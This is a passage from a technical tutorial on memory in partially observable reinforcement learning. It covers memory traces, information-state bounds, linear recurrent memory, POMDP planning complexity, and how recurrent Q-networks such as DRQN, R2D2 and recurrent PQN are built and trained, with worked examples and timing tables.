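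A learned memory is not the only alternative to a window. Eberhard, Muehlebach and Vernade (2025), in *Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Memory Traces*, studied a running average of past observations:

$$z_t = \lambda z_{t-1} + (1-\lambda)\, o_t$$

Each observation is a vector with a 1 in its own position and 0 elsewhere. The trace $z_t$ has one entry for each possible observation, however long the history, and $\lambda$ controls how slowly past observations fade from it. Eberhard and colleagues proved that if $\lambda$ is a rational number between 0 and 1, different finite histories always produce different traces, so in principle the trace preserves the entire history.

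Recovering this information from the trace is harder. If two histories agree on their last $m$ observations, their traces are at most $\sqrt{2}\lambda^m$ apart. A value function that distinguishes them must change sharply over a tiny distance, and sharp functions take more data to learn. With 50 observations to remember and $\lambda = ½$, the sign contributes about one part in $10^{15}$ to the final trace. Setting $\lambda = 49/50$ maximizes the sign's contribution, but it is still only about 0.7%.

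Eberhard and colleagues compared the two kinds of memory by the logarithm of the size of the set of functions a learner must search, a quantity that enters their bound on the error after a given amount of data. Traces and windows are equivalent by this measure when $\lambda$ is below ½, but for larger $\lambda$ it can be far smaller for traces. In the T-maze, with $|\Omega|$ possible observations, it grows at least as fast as $|\Omega|^k$ for a long enough window and no faster than $k^{|\Omega|-1}$ for a trace. With four observations and $k = 50$, that is roughly $10^{30}$ against 125,000, ignoring constant factors. With 100 possible observations, the exponent for the trace would be 99, so the result is of little help for an agent that learns from camera images.

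These bounds apply to predicting rewards under a fixed policy from recorded data. Eberhard and colleagues also tested learning during interaction. In one task, an agent drifted at random along a line of 1,001 positions and received one of 11 possible readings, which was pure noise half the time. The trace needed 11 weights, whereas a table over windows of five readings would need 161,051. Over 100 seeds, the trace gave clearly lower prediction error than the table.

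They then trained agents in the T-maze with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method, using 50 seeds. One agent had a frame stack as long as the corridor, so its input always included the sign. It still fell behind the agent using the trace as corridors grew, because its network became very large and hard to train. However, Eberhard and colleagues set $\lambda$ to $(k-1)/k$, which requires knowing the length of the corridor in advance, whereas a recurrent network would have to learn how long to remember.

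### How good a learned summary has to be

The belief is a perfect summary of the history, and a learned hidden state will usually fall short of it. Seyedsalehi, Akbarzadeh and colleagues (2023), in *Approximate information state based convergence analysis of recurrent Q-learning*, measure the shortfall by what the summary can predict. Let $h_t$ be a summary of the history $H_t$, and let $\tilde r$ and $\tilde P$ be predictions of the next reward and the next summary that use only $h_t$ and the action. The summary is an approximate information state with errors $\eta$ and $\delta$ if, for every history and action,

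$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}[r_t \mid H_t,a_t] - \tilde r(h_t,a_t)\right| \le \eta, \qquad d\left(\Pr(h_{t+1} \mid H_t,a_t),\; \tilde P(\cdot \mid h_t,a_t)\right) \le \delta$$

where $d$ is a distance between probability distributions, such as total variation. In other words, knowing the full history would hardly improve either prediction. The summary need not reveal the environment's state, or even be enough to reconstruct the belief.

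An agent that plans as if $\tilde r$ and $\tilde P$ were exact then loses a limited amount compared with the best use of the full history:

$$\text{loss} \;\le\; \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\left[\eta + \gamma\,\delta\,\rho(V)\right]$$

With total variation as the distance, $\rho(V)$ is the gap between the largest and smallest values the agent assigns to any summary.

In the two-state problem, an agent without memory has the same summary at every step, so it predicts the next summary perfectly and $\delta = 0$. Under uniform exploration it predicts a reward of 0 for action A, whereas the full history would show whether A is about to earn +1 or −1, so $\eta = 1$. The bound is therefore 2 × 10 × 1 = 20. The actual loss can also be 20, because after the first A an agent with memory can expect a return of 10, while a memoryless agent that keeps choosing A will get −10. If the summary is the last action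 instead, both errors and the loss are 0 from the second step on.

At longer horizons the bound can become useless. With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, no policy can lose more than 200. But if both errors are 0.01 and the values span their full range, the bound is 398.

Seyedsalehi and colleagues also proved that recurrent Q-learning converges. The proof relies on the fact that the environment's state, the observation, the hidden state and the action are together Markov, although the hidden state alone is not. The limit has the same form as the one Singh and colleagues found, with the hidden state in place of the observation, so it still depends on how the agent explores. Q-learning on windows is a special case in which the hidden state is a list of recent observations and actions.

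The theorem assumes that there are finitely many hidden states, that the agent stores a separate Q-value for each pair of hidden state and action, and that the exploration policy and the update rule $f$ stay fixed while the Q-values converge. It also assumes that every combination of environment state, observation, hidden state and action keeps occurring. Seyedsalehi and colleagues call this condition mild, but taken literally it excludes very good memories. In the two-state problem, a memory of "A" is useful because it never occurs in state 1, which violates the condition. The argument probably requires only that every pair of hidden state and action keeps occurring.

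Recurrent Q-networks normally learn what to remember from the errors in their Q-values. The error bound led Seyedsalehi and colleagues to train the memory to predict the next reward and observation instead, and to use the Q-learning errors to train only the layers that read the memory. They compared this with a version of R2D2, a recurrent Q-learning agent from 2019, on 22 small grid-world tasks with five seeds each. R2D2 scored slightly higher on most of the easier tasks. On seven of the harder ones, R2D2 never scored. The modified agent made at least some progress on six of those seven, and reached 0.93 out of a maximum near 1 on one that involved finding a key and unlocking a door.

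Better memory may be only part of the explanation. Rewards in these tasks are rare, so an agent that learns only from reward has almost nothing to learn from at first, whereas predicting observations gives it something to learn from at every step. The prediction error fell at about the time scores began to rise, but having more to learn from could explain both changes.

### What a linear memory can track

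An LSTM updates its memory nonlinearly. A linear recurrent network multiplies its old memory by a matrix and adds a function of the new input, so it trains much faster because the computation can run in parallel across time steps. Linear recurrent networks also perform well on memory benchmarks, which is surprising at first sight because the belief update is nonlinear.

Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, explain part of this by working with logarithms. Multiplying a probability by a likelihood becomes addition, and the final division that makes the probabilities sum to 1 can wait until the agent needs them. The obstacle is the prediction step, which adds up probabilities from all the states that could lead to the same place, and the logarithm of a sum is not a sum of logarithms. But if every state leads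 to exactly one other, and no two lead to the same one, there is nothing to add up. The probabilities only change places. With $w_t$ for the logarithms of the unnormalised belief, known as logits, and $P$ for the matrix that moves them around,

$$w_t = P\,w_{t-1} + \log \Pr(o_t \mid s)$$

The last term is a vector with one entry for each state $s$. This is a linear recurrent network that reproduces the belief exactly.

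The robot on the ring satisfies the condition. Its sensor is right 90% of the time, so each reading adds log 0.9 = −0.105 to the log-likelihood of each cell that matches it and log 0.1 = −2.303 to that of every other cell.

| Step | Cell 1 (door) | Cell 2 (door) | Cell 3 (wall) | Cell 4 (wall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Add "door" | −0.105 | −0.105 | −2.303 | −2.303 |
| Shift one cell | −2.303 | −0.105 | −0.105 | −2.303 |
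| Add "wall" | −4.605 | −2.408 | −0.211 | −2.408 |
| Exponentiate | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.09 |

The last row matches the belief from Bayes' rule.

When the agent's actions affect its next state, the matrix must change with the action, so a network with one fixed matrix is not enough. The exact result also requires that no action lead from two different states to the same next state. Many ordinary environments don't meet this condition. For example, a robot that drives east into a wall ends up in the same cell as if it had started one cell further west, and in the two-state problem, action A leads to state 2 from both states.

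Real movements are rarely perfectly predictable, so Zhao and colleagues also considered transitions that depart from the deterministic pattern with a small probability, of order $\varepsilon$. They used a memory that gradually discounts old evidence:

$$w_t = (1-\beta)\,P\,w_{t-1} + \beta \log \Pr(o_t \mid s)$$

Without discounting, the memory would continue to indicate the old state after an unexpected move, but if it discounted too quickly, a single misleading reading could make it indicate the wrong one. When $\beta$ is proportional to $1/\log(1/\varepsilon)$, with a small enough constant of proportionality, the long-run probability that the highest entry of $w_t$ points to the wrong state is of order $\varepsilon \log(1/\varepsilon)$. The full Bayesian calculation has an error probability of the same order, so the linear memory is worse by at most a constant factor when $\varepsilon$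 is small. As $\varepsilon$ falls from 0.01 to 0.001, $\varepsilon \log(1/\varepsilon)$ falls from 0.046 to 0.007.

This second result requires some form of observability. In the version without actions, two states may look the same as long as the observation sequences that follow them differ, as they do on the ring. In the version with actions, the proof requires every state to have its own distribution of observations, which again excludes aliasing in the strict sense.

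Zhao and colleagues point out that memory helps little in very random environments. If a two-state environment picks its next state by coin toss at every step, past observations carry no information about the current state, and an agent that uses only the latest reading is already optimal. Memory helps most when the environment is predictable enough for old observations to stay relevant but the sensors do not reveal the state directly.

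Training may not find a suitable linear memory even when one exists. Zhao and colleagues built a game in which an agent moves around a ring of 12 positions, guided by four beacons. The agent slips 5% of the time and overshoots another 5%. When trained with PPO on eight seeds, agents given a hand-built linear memory did better than those that had to learn one. A standard linear network with 12 memory units, the same number as the hand-built version, did much worse. Enlarging it to 256 units narrowed the gap but did not close it.

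### How hard planning is

Even an agent that has learned the transition and observation functions perfectly still has to plan. For an MDP, planning time grows only polynomially with the number of states and actions. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed in 1987 that planning for a POMDP with a finite horizon is PSPACE-complete, which makes it as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Most researchers believe that PSPACE-complete problems have no efficient general solution. Golowich and colleagues list several later results that extend the hardness to finding approximately optimal policies. With an infinite horizon and discounting, no algorithm can always determine whether some policy achieves a given return.

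Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, some POMDPs have no optimal policy with a description of polynomial size. Golowich and colleagues proved a similar result for near-optimal policies. The weights of a trained recurrent network are a description of its policy, so if the assumptions behind these results hold, no training method can make networks of moderate size near-optimal on every POMDP.

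These are worst cases. In the simpler construction from 1987, the agent receives no information about the hidden state. Planning becomes much easier when the sensors are at least somewhat informative, as defined by the observability condition above. Golowich and colleagues gave an algorithm for this case that plans over short windows of recent actions and observations. The window length grows only logarithmically with the size of the problem, and the running time is quasi-polynomial, roughly $n^{\log n}$ for a problem of size $n$. At $n = 1{,}000$, with base-2 logarithms, that is about $10^{30}$, which is impractical but far smaller than $2^n$, which is about $10^{301}$.

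Golowich and colleagues also gave a matching lower bound, showing that no algorithm could do substantially better if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds. This is the conjecture that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time, and it is false. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) gives a faster algorithm, and Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) discusses OpenAI's refutation, which came with a machine-checked proof.

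The lower bound has therefore lost its support, as has a companion result that planning stays hard when the sensors distinguish every pair of states but not every pair of beliefs. A polynomial-time planner for observable POMDPs may now be possible, but the refutation does not provide one. The lower bound's proof translates logic problems into POMDPs, so a fast method for the logic problems does not solve POMDPs. Neither the quasi-polynomial algorithm nor the PSPACE result depended on the hypothesis.

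### From theorems to trained networks

*Finite-Time Convergence and Regret Guarantees for Neural Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) proves guarantees for a method that trains a deep network on the agent's own experience as it arrives. The network estimates Q-values from a window of recent actions and observations, and a separate step gradually shifts the policy towards actions with higher estimates. The method is closer to practice than a tabular one, though it is neither recurrent nor a form of Q-learning.

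The theorem bounds regret, the total shortfall from the optimal policy's value over $N$ steps of experience. Regret grows no faster than $N^{5/6}$, apart from logarithmic factors, so the bound on the average shortfall shrinks in proportion to $N^{-1/6}$. This is slow, because halving that bound takes 64 times as much experience.

The conditions are demanding. Any two histories that share their last $\ell$ steps must lead to beliefs that differ by at most $(1-\rho)^\ell$, for some constant $\rho$ between 0 and 1. A T-maze with a corridor longer than the window violates this, since two such histories can lead to opposite beliefs about the correct turn. The agent's experience must also cover the situations that an optimal policy would encounter. The simplest form of the guarantee requires a network at least $N^2$ units wide, where $N$ is the number of steps of experience. A million steps would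 therefore require a trillion units per layer, while the first DQN had a layer of 256 units.

Such enormous width helps the proof by letting the weights stay close to their random starting values, where a deep network behaves almost like a linear model. The weights of a recurrent network that has to learn what to store presumably need to move much further. Huang and colleagues mention an earlier finite-time analysis of recurrent networks by Cayci and Eryilmaz, but it assumes independent samples, whereas an agent's successive experiences are closely related.

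Huang and colleagues tested their method on a small maze with 11 states and seven observations. All the agents did poorly with a window of one step. Performance improved greatly with two steps and only a little more with four. Q-learning with the same windows was unstable. They attribute this to the maximum in its target. The largest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high.

None of these theorems covers a recurrent Q-network as people train one in practice. The network's hidden state is a vector of real numbers that may never repeat exactly, so a table cannot hold a separate entry for each value. Its exploration changes as its estimates change, which was enough to prevent a stable preference in the two-state problem. It also learns from a replay memory filled by many earlier policies, so the environment states behind a given input occur in proportions that match no single policy.

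The biggest gap concerns the update rule $f$, which Seyedsalehi and colleagues hold fixed in their proof. They leave open whether learning a summary and its Q-values together converges. In a recurrent Q-network, each adjustment to $f$ changes what every hidden state represents, including those for which the network has already learned good Q-values. Training must also find a useful $f$. The one-bit rule for the T-maze works for a corridor of any length, and an LSTM can represent it closely, yet the success rate in Bakker's experiments began to fall once corridors exceeded 50 steps.

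## How a recurrent Q-network is built and trained

DRQN learns how to update its memory and how to estimate Q-values at the same time, by adjusting all its weights to reduce the same Q-learning error. Hausknecht and Stone kept most of DQN, but they replaced one layer with a recurrent one, cut the input from four frames to one, and changed how the agent samples from its replay memory. The recurrent layer is easy to add, but replay is harder to adapt because the layer builds up its memory from consecutive steps, while DQN samples steps from replay in random order.

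### From image to Q-values

The input is a single greyscale image. Three convolutional layers process it, as in the 2015 version of DQN, and an LSTM replaces DQN's first fully connected layer.

| Layer | Operation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Input | One frame | 84 × 84 |
| Convolution 1 | 32 filters of 8 × 8, moving 4 pixels at a time | 20 × 20 × 32 |
| Convolution 2 | 64 filters of 4 × 4, moving 2 at a time | 9 × 9 × 64 |
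| Convolution 3 | 64 filters of 3 × 3, moving 1 at a time | 7 × 7 × 64 |
| LSTM | 512 units with memory | 512 |
| Output | A weighted sum for each action | Up to 18 Q-values |

The last convolution produces 7 × 7 × 64 = 3,136 numbers, each of which depends on a patch of the screen 36 pixels wide. None of them can encode motion, because the convolutions receive only one frame, so the network can estimate velocity only through the LSTM.

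DRQN replaces DQN's fully connected layer, which has about 1.6 million weights, with an LSTM that has about 7.5 million, or about 99% of all the weights in DRQN. The LSTM is larger because it computes four quantities for each unit where an ordinary layer computes one, and each of the four also depends on the LSTM's previous output.

Hausknecht and Stone tried four designs on the game Beam Rider. Replacing the fully connected layer with an LSTM gave a score 709% higher than the weakest design's, while keeping that layer and putting the LSTM on top of it gave a score 418% higher. They suggest that the LSTM benefits from direct access to the convolutional features. In both positions, the score fell when they followed the LSTM with a rectifier, which sets negative values to zero. This evidence comes from a single game, on which the finished DRQN still did worse than DQN.

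### What the gates do

An LSTM carries two vectors from step to step, the cell state $c_t$ and the output $h_t$, which together make up its hidden state. With $x_t$ for the 3,136 image features, the update is

$$
\begin{aligned}
f_t &= \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f) \\
i_t &= \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i) \\
u_t &= \sigma(W_u x_t + U_u h_{t-1} + b_u) \\
g_t &= \tanh(W_g x_t + U_g h_{t-1} + b_g) \\
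c_t &= f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t \\
h_t &= u_t \odot \tanh(c_t)
\end{aligned}
$$

The matrices $W$ and $U$ and the vectors $b$ are learned weights. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, $\tanh$ maps it to a value between −1 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry.

The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of each old cell value the LSTM keeps. The vector $g_t$ holds candidate values, and the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of each the LSTM adds to the cell. The output gate $u_t$ sets how much of each cell appears in $h_t$, from which the last layer computes the Q-values. A cell can therefore store a fact for many steps and affect decisions only when the fact becomes relevant.

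Suppose a ball is at column 10 in one frame and column 13 in the next, then disappears behind an obstacle for two frames. Two recurrent cells are enough to track it, one for position and one for velocity.

| Frame | Ball seen at | Position cell | Velocity cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 − 0 = 10 |
| 2 | 13 | 13 | 13 − 10 = 3 |
| 3 | Hidden | 13 + 3 = 16 | 3 |
| 4 | Hidden | 16 + 3 = 19 | 3 |

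The network's velocity estimate is wrong after frame 1 because its memory starts at zero, so it computes a jump from column 0. Frame 2 corrects the estimate.

While the ball is visible, both forget gates should be near 0 and both input gates near 1, so that new values replace old ones. When the ball disappears, the network must ignore the blank frames but keep updating its estimate of the ball's position. The velocity cell therefore needs a forget gate near 1 and an input gate near 0, which keeps its value at 3. The position cell needs both gates near 1, with the stored velocity as its candidate, so that its value increases by 3 at every step.

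The gates receive the image features, so their values can differ between frames where the ball is visible and frames where it is hidden. Let $d$ be a feature that equals 1 when the filters detect a ball and 0 otherwise. A forget gate of $\sigma(6 - 12d)$ is 0.998 for a blank frame and 0.002 for a frame with a ball. With a gate value of 0.998, the velocity cell keeps 98% of its value after ten blank frames. With a value of 0.9, it would keep only 35%.

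An actual LSTM would store positions as fractions of the screen width, since its candidate values cannot exceed 1. Training also need not produce this arrangement. The network could learn to spread position and velocity over many cells, or to keep only the information about the ball needed to choose an action.

Some recurrent Q-networks use a gated recurrent unit (GRU), which has no separate cell state. Wang, He and Jin (2026), in *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, give its update as

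$$
\begin{aligned}
\tilde h_t &= \tanh\left(W x_t + U (r_t \odot h_{t-1}) + b\right) \\
h_t &= (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot \tilde h_t
\end{aligned}
$$

The GRU's update gate $z_t$ replaces the LSTM's forget and input gates, so the fractions it takes from the old value and the candidate $\tilde h_t$ always sum to one. The reset gate $r_t$ controls how much of the old hidden state goes into the candidate. To follow the hidden ball, a GRU has to compute 16 as a new candidate and overwrite the old value, because it cannot keep 13 and add 3 to it. But it has only three sets of weights per unit, while the LSTM has four.

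### Why past actions belong in the input

DRQN receives images but not its own actions. The belief update requires those actions, because both the transition function $T(s,a,s')$ and the observation function $O(s',a,o)$ depend on them.

A recurrent network can partly make up for the missing input. When it acts greedily, its previous hidden state determines its last action, so in principle it can infer that action. In the two-state problem where the best policy alternates between A and B, DRQN could learn to alternate even though every observation is identical. But an ε-greedy agent sometimes acts at random, and the hidden state does not record these random actions. If a random action replaces the planned one there, the agent loses 1. An agent that remembers its last action then recovers at once, whereas one that keeps to its alternating schedule loses 1 again before it is back in step. Replay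 adds another difficulty, because the stored actions came from earlier versions of the network, whose greedy actions may have been different.

In *On Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning for POMDPs*, Zhu, Li and Poupart (2017) added the missing input with the Action-specific Deep Recurrent Q-Network (ADRQN), whose LSTM receives each new image together with the action that led to it. They first encoded the action as 18 numbers, with a 1 for the chosen action and 0 for the others, and attached these to the image features. This worked badly, which they attribute to the imbalance between the 18 action numbers and the 3,136 image features. They then used a small layer to expand the 18 numbers to 512 before attaching them. The replay memory stores each step as $(\{a_{t-1}, o_t\}, a_t, r_t, o_{t+1})$, which keeps each observation paired with the action that led to it.

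On a version of Pong with half the frames blanked out at random, ADRQN averaged 4.6 points and Zhu and colleagues' own DRQN averaged −8.3, over ten games each. This gap overstates the benefit of including past actions in the input. Hausknecht and Stone had reported 12.1 for DRQN in a similar test, so the DRQN that Zhu and colleagues trained may have been weak. On Asteroids with half the frames hidden, ADRQN scored 1,034 and DRQN scored 986, a difference much smaller than the variation from game to game. The theoretical argument for including actions is stronger than these results, and later agents have generally included them. R2D2 feeds the previous action and reward into its LSTM, and so does the agent in *Direct Advantage Estimation for Scalable and Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

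### Backpropagation through time

To train a neural network, a program works backwards from the output error, computing how much each weight contributed to it. A recurrent network complicates this because an error may result from something the network failed to store several steps earlier. For example, the agent may misplace the paddle at frame 4 because the input gate did not save the ball's velocity at frame 2.

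Backpropagation through time treats the network as a chain of copies with identical weights, one for each time step, where each copy passes its hidden state to the next. The program runs the chain forwards over a sequence of observations and computes a Q-learning error at each step. It then works backwards through the chain, adds up how each weight at each step affected the errors that came later, and updates the weights once after the whole pass.

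The signal weakens as it travels back. Along the direct path through the cell state, each step multiplies it by the forget gate:

$$\frac{\partial c_t}{\partial c_{t-k}} \approx f_t \odot f_{t-1} \odot \cdots \odot f_{t-k+1}$$

A signal keeps 61% of its strength over 50 steps if the forget gates are at 0.99, but only 0.5% if they are at 0.9. An LSTM can learn to hold these gates near 1, which is its advantage over simpler recurrent networks. Signals can also grow too large through the other paths, so Hausknecht and Stone clipped the LSTM's gradients at 10.

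An Atari episode can last thousands of steps, so backpropagating through a whole episode takes a lot of computation. DRQN therefore backpropagates through only ten steps, a shortcut known as truncated backpropagation through time. As a result, training does not directly reward storing information that becomes useful only after more than ten steps. The network may still retain information for longer during play, because it applies the same learned update at every step and its hidden state is not reset during a game. For example, a rule such as "keep the velocity while the ball is hidden" works for 30 hidden frames even if training included only five.

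### Which hidden state should start a replayed sequence?

DQN can train on stored steps in random order because each step contains the network's full input. A recurrent network also needs a hidden state, which is built from earlier observations. If training draws a short sequence from the middle of an episode, the observations from before that sequence are missing.

In the moving-ball example, suppose the replayed sequence starts at frame 2 with the hidden state set to zero. The ball is at column 13, so the network computes a velocity of 13 − 0 = 13. Once the ball is hidden, the network places it at column 26 and then 39, when it is really at 16 and 19. If the sequence starts at frame 3, none of the images shows the ball, and the network cannot place it at all. In both cases, training adjusts the weights to reduce errors that the network would not have made during play, when its memory included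 frame 1.

There are four common remedies, and an agent can combine some of them.

| Method | Hidden state at the start | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Whole episodes | Zero, as at the start of play | Long runs of similar steps, with lengths that vary |
| Zero start | Zero, even in mid-episode | Earlier information is missing |
| Stored state | The state the agent had when it played | An older version of the network computed it |
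| Burn-in | The state after a run over the preceding steps | Extra computation, and nothing from before the run |

Hausknecht and Stone compared training on whole episodes with training on shorter segments that each start from a zero hidden state. The two methods scored similarly across a set of games, so they chose zero starts, which are simpler. Zhu and colleagues did the same. Atari was an easy test for zero starts because, when two or three frames contain nearly everything that matters, the network recovers the missing information within a few steps.

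Storing the hidden state takes little memory, but the stored numbers become outdated as training changes the weights that determine their meaning. Suppose an old version of the network kept position in one cell and velocity in another, and training has since swapped the two. The current network would then process a ball at column 13 with velocity 3 as if it were at column 3 with velocity 13.

Burn-in avoids this problem because it uses the current weights. The network runs over the first part of the sequence without training, then trains on the rest. In the ball example, a burn-in over frames 1 and 2 gives the right position and velocity by frame 3. But burn-in cannot recover information from a sign that the agent passed before the burn-in began.

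### The DeepMind Lab test

Kapturowski, Ostrovski and colleagues compared these choices in *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which introduced R2D2. They used several tasks from DeepMind Lab, a set of 3D environments where the agent has a first-person view and so often needs to remember what is behind it. Each network started from either a zero state or a stored one, ran through a burn-in of 0, 20 or 40 steps, and then trained on a sequence of 80 steps.

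Besides scores, they measured how far each method distorts the Q-values. Let $h_{t+i}$ be the hidden state that the agent stored at step $t+i$ when it played, and $\hat h_{t+i}$ the state that the network reaches at the same step during training. With $q(\cdot\,;\hat\theta)$ for the Q-values that the current weights $\hat\theta$ compute from a hidden state, the discrepancy is

$$\Delta Q = \frac{\left\lVert q(\hat h_{t+i};\hat\theta) - q(h_{t+i};\hat\theta)\right\rVert_2}{\left|\max_{a,j}\, q(\hat h_{t+j};\hat\theta)_a\right|}$$

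$\Delta Q$ is the Euclidean distance between the two lists of Q-values, divided by the largest Q-value in the sequence so that values are comparable across tasks. If the training state gives Q-values of 4.0 and 5.0 for two actions, the stored state gives 4.3 and 4.6, and the largest value in the sequence is 5.0, then $\Delta Q$ is 0.5 / 5.0, or 10%. Both lists are computed with the current weights, so any difference between them comes from the hidden state. Kapturowski and colleagues computed $\Delta Q$ at the first and last of the steps used for training.

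Starting from a zero state produced by far the largest discrepancy. It shrank by the end of the sequence, as the network recovered from its artificial start, but remained well above the discrepancy with stored states. Burn-in alone reduced the discrepancy at the first training step and had little effect at the last one, but still noticeably improved scores. Stored states improved scores more, and more consistently. Stored states with burn-in gave the smallest discrepancy at the end of the sequence and the most reliable gains, so R2D2 uses both, with a burn-in of 40 steps.

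The scores and the last-step results are better evidence that stored states help than the first-step comparison is. Without burn-in, a network that starts from the stored state has $\hat h_t = h_t$, so its first-step discrepancy is zero by definition. The measure also treats the stored states as correct, even though they are stale.

Kapturowski and colleagues informally tested whether burn-in helps only because the network processes more steps. They trained on the full sequence, including the burn-in steps, with the recurrent state initialized to zero, and the network did worse than with burn-in. They suspect that the first outputs from a zero state are so inaccurate that learning from them damages the weights.

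More recent evidence suggests that moderate staleness does little harm. *Investigating Action Encodings in Recurrent Neural Networks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a method that refreshes stored states by adjusting them to reduce the training error, and found little difference from leaving them stale. This is compatible with the DeepMind Lab results, because a somewhat outdated state can be much better than an empty one and only slightly worse than a refreshed one.

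### R2D2's training loop

R2D2 separates playing from learning. Many copies of the agent, known as actors, collect experience in parallel, while a single learner trains the network. The loop runs as follows:

1. Each of 256 actors plays its own copy of the environment ε-greedily, with its own value of ε, and regularly copies the learner's latest weights. Its hidden state starts at zero in each new episode.
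2. At every step, the actor feeds the network the new observation, its previous action and its previous reward. It records the observation, action, reward and hidden state.
3. The actor cuts its experience into sequences of 80 steps, with neighbouring sequences overlapping by 40, and sends them to the replay memory. No sequence crosses from one episode into the next.
4. The learner draws 64 sequences, favouring those with large errors.
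5. It loads the stored hidden state into both the main network and the target network, and runs both over 40 burn-in steps without computing gradients.
6. It runs both networks over the 80 training steps and computes a target for each from the next five rewards plus an estimate of the value that follows. The main network picks the action for that estimate and the target network supplies its value, which reduces the tendency of the maximum to pick overestimates.
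7. It applies backpropagation through time across the 80 steps and updates the weights.
8. It gives each sequence a new priority, equal to 0.9 times its largest error plus 0.1 times its average error.
9. Every 2,500 updates, it copies the main network's weights to the target network.

The priority in step 8 depends mostly on the largest error because averaging over 80 time steps can obscure a single large one. Because the sequences overlap, most time steps appear in two of them, at a different distance from the start in each.

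The target network in step 5 also needs a hidden state, but the one stored in the replay memory came from a copy of the main network. The agents in *Investigating Action Encodings in Recurrent Neural Networks in Reinforcement Learning* also start the target network from the main network's stored state. The two networks have slightly different weights, so this adds a little more staleness.

### What recurrence costs

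Recurrence is cheap while an agent plays, because each new step needs only one frame and the previous hidden state. Training is where it becomes expensive. Hausknecht and Stone timed the backward pass on a single graphics processor:

| Network | Frames per input | Steps unrolled | Backward pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recurrence | 4 | None | 13.6 ms |
| No recurrence | 10 | None | 26.7 ms |
| LSTM | 1 | 10 | 77.3 ms |
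| LSTM | 1 | 30 | 204.5 ms |
| LSTM | 10 | 30 | 491.1 ms |

A DRQN that unrolls ten steps and a DQN that stacks ten frames use the same ten images, but the backward pass takes 2.9 times as long for the DRQN. Over the 10 million iterations of a full training run, the backward passes take about nine days for the DRQN and three for the DQN. Combining a ten-frame stack with 30 unrolled steps would raise this to over 56 days. Stacking is faster because it adds channels only to the first convolution, whereas an unrolled network repeats all three convolutions for every frame.

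DRQN takes extra time, but each unrolled sequence can yield ten Q-value errors to learn from, compared with one from a frame stack. These errors come from consecutive moments of one game, so they carry less information than errors from ten independent examples would.

*Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow* (Clark, Evers and Hare, 2025) works out the same trade-off for R2D2. A batch of 64 sequences, each with 40 burn-in steps and 80 training steps, needs 64 × 120 × 2 = 15,360 passes through the convolutional layers, counting both the main network and the target network. The batch updates 5,120 Q-values, but they come from only 64 separate stretches of play. Adding R2D2's method to Beyond the Rainbow, a strong descendant of DQN designed for a desktop computer, lowered its scores. Larger batches reduced the drop, which fits the view that similar consecutive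 steps make poor training data.

Their alternative, called RISE, avoids most of the convolutions. As the agent plays, a fixed image classifier pretrained on ordinary photographs turns each frame into 512 numbers, which the replay memory stores. These numbers stay valid because the classifier never changes. During training, an LSTM reads the stored numbers for the last 160 frames, and only the current frame passes through the trainable convolutions. A batch of 256 Q-values then needs 512 convolutional passes. On five Atari games, RISE scored 22.9% higher than a conventional LSTM in the same agent and took 84% less time. The conventional LSTM had a context of only 20 frames, because Clark and colleagues found that 160 would have taken more than 300 hours, so the difference in scores partly reflects RISE's longer memory.

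A fixed classifier may miss details that matter in a particular game. Clark and colleagues also tried storing the output of the agent's own convolutional layers, which becomes outdated as those layers learn. This performed only slightly worse than the fixed classifier, which again suggests that outdated data does little harm.

### Q-learning without replay

Most of these difficulties come from learning on old data, so another solution is to avoid it. *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (Gallici, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) introduced the parallelised Q-network (PQN), which has neither a large replay memory nor a target network. It plays many copies of the environment at once, trains on the latest steps from all of them, and then discards those steps. The copies are at different points in their episodes, so each batch contains varied examples without random sampling from old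 steps.

DQN needed a target network because its training targets were computed from its own estimates, so an increase in one estimate could drive further increases. PQN instead relies on layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside each layer to have a mean of zero and a fixed spread. Gallici and colleagues proved that a wide enough network with layer normalisation and a mild penalty on large weights converges without a target network. The theorem covers a feedforward network whose input is the state, so it does not extend to a recurrent version that has to learn its own memory.

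PQN also uses more of the actual reward in its targets. Working backwards from the end of each short stretch of play, it computes

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma\left[\lambda R_{t+1} + (1-\lambda)\max_{a'} Q(h_{t+1}, a')\right]$$

where $h_{t+1}$ is the hidden state in the recurrent version. Suppose the reward is 1, the network's best estimate for the next step is 5, and the return computed for that step is 7. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the target is 1 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 5) = 6.4. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 gives the ordinary one-step target. On ten Atari games, 0.65 did much better than 0.

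A recurrent PQN has almost no starting-state problem. For Craftax, a survival game with many tasks to complete, Gallici and colleagues ran 1,024 copies of the game for 128 steps each, or 131,072 steps in total. They then updated the network, a 512-unit LSTM that also takes the previous action as input, 16 times before collecting more data. An agent can carry its hidden state over from the previous stretch, so the state at the start of each sequence is at most a few dozen updates old and needs no burn-in. Backpropagation still stops at the start of the 128 steps, which limits the learning of long dependencies.

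After a billion steps, the recurrent PQN reached 16% of the maximum score in Craftax, compared with 15.3% for a recurrent version of PPO, in similar training time. Adding a replay memory of a million steps to PQN didn't change the final score but made training about six times slower, because the memory took up around 30 GB on the GPU.

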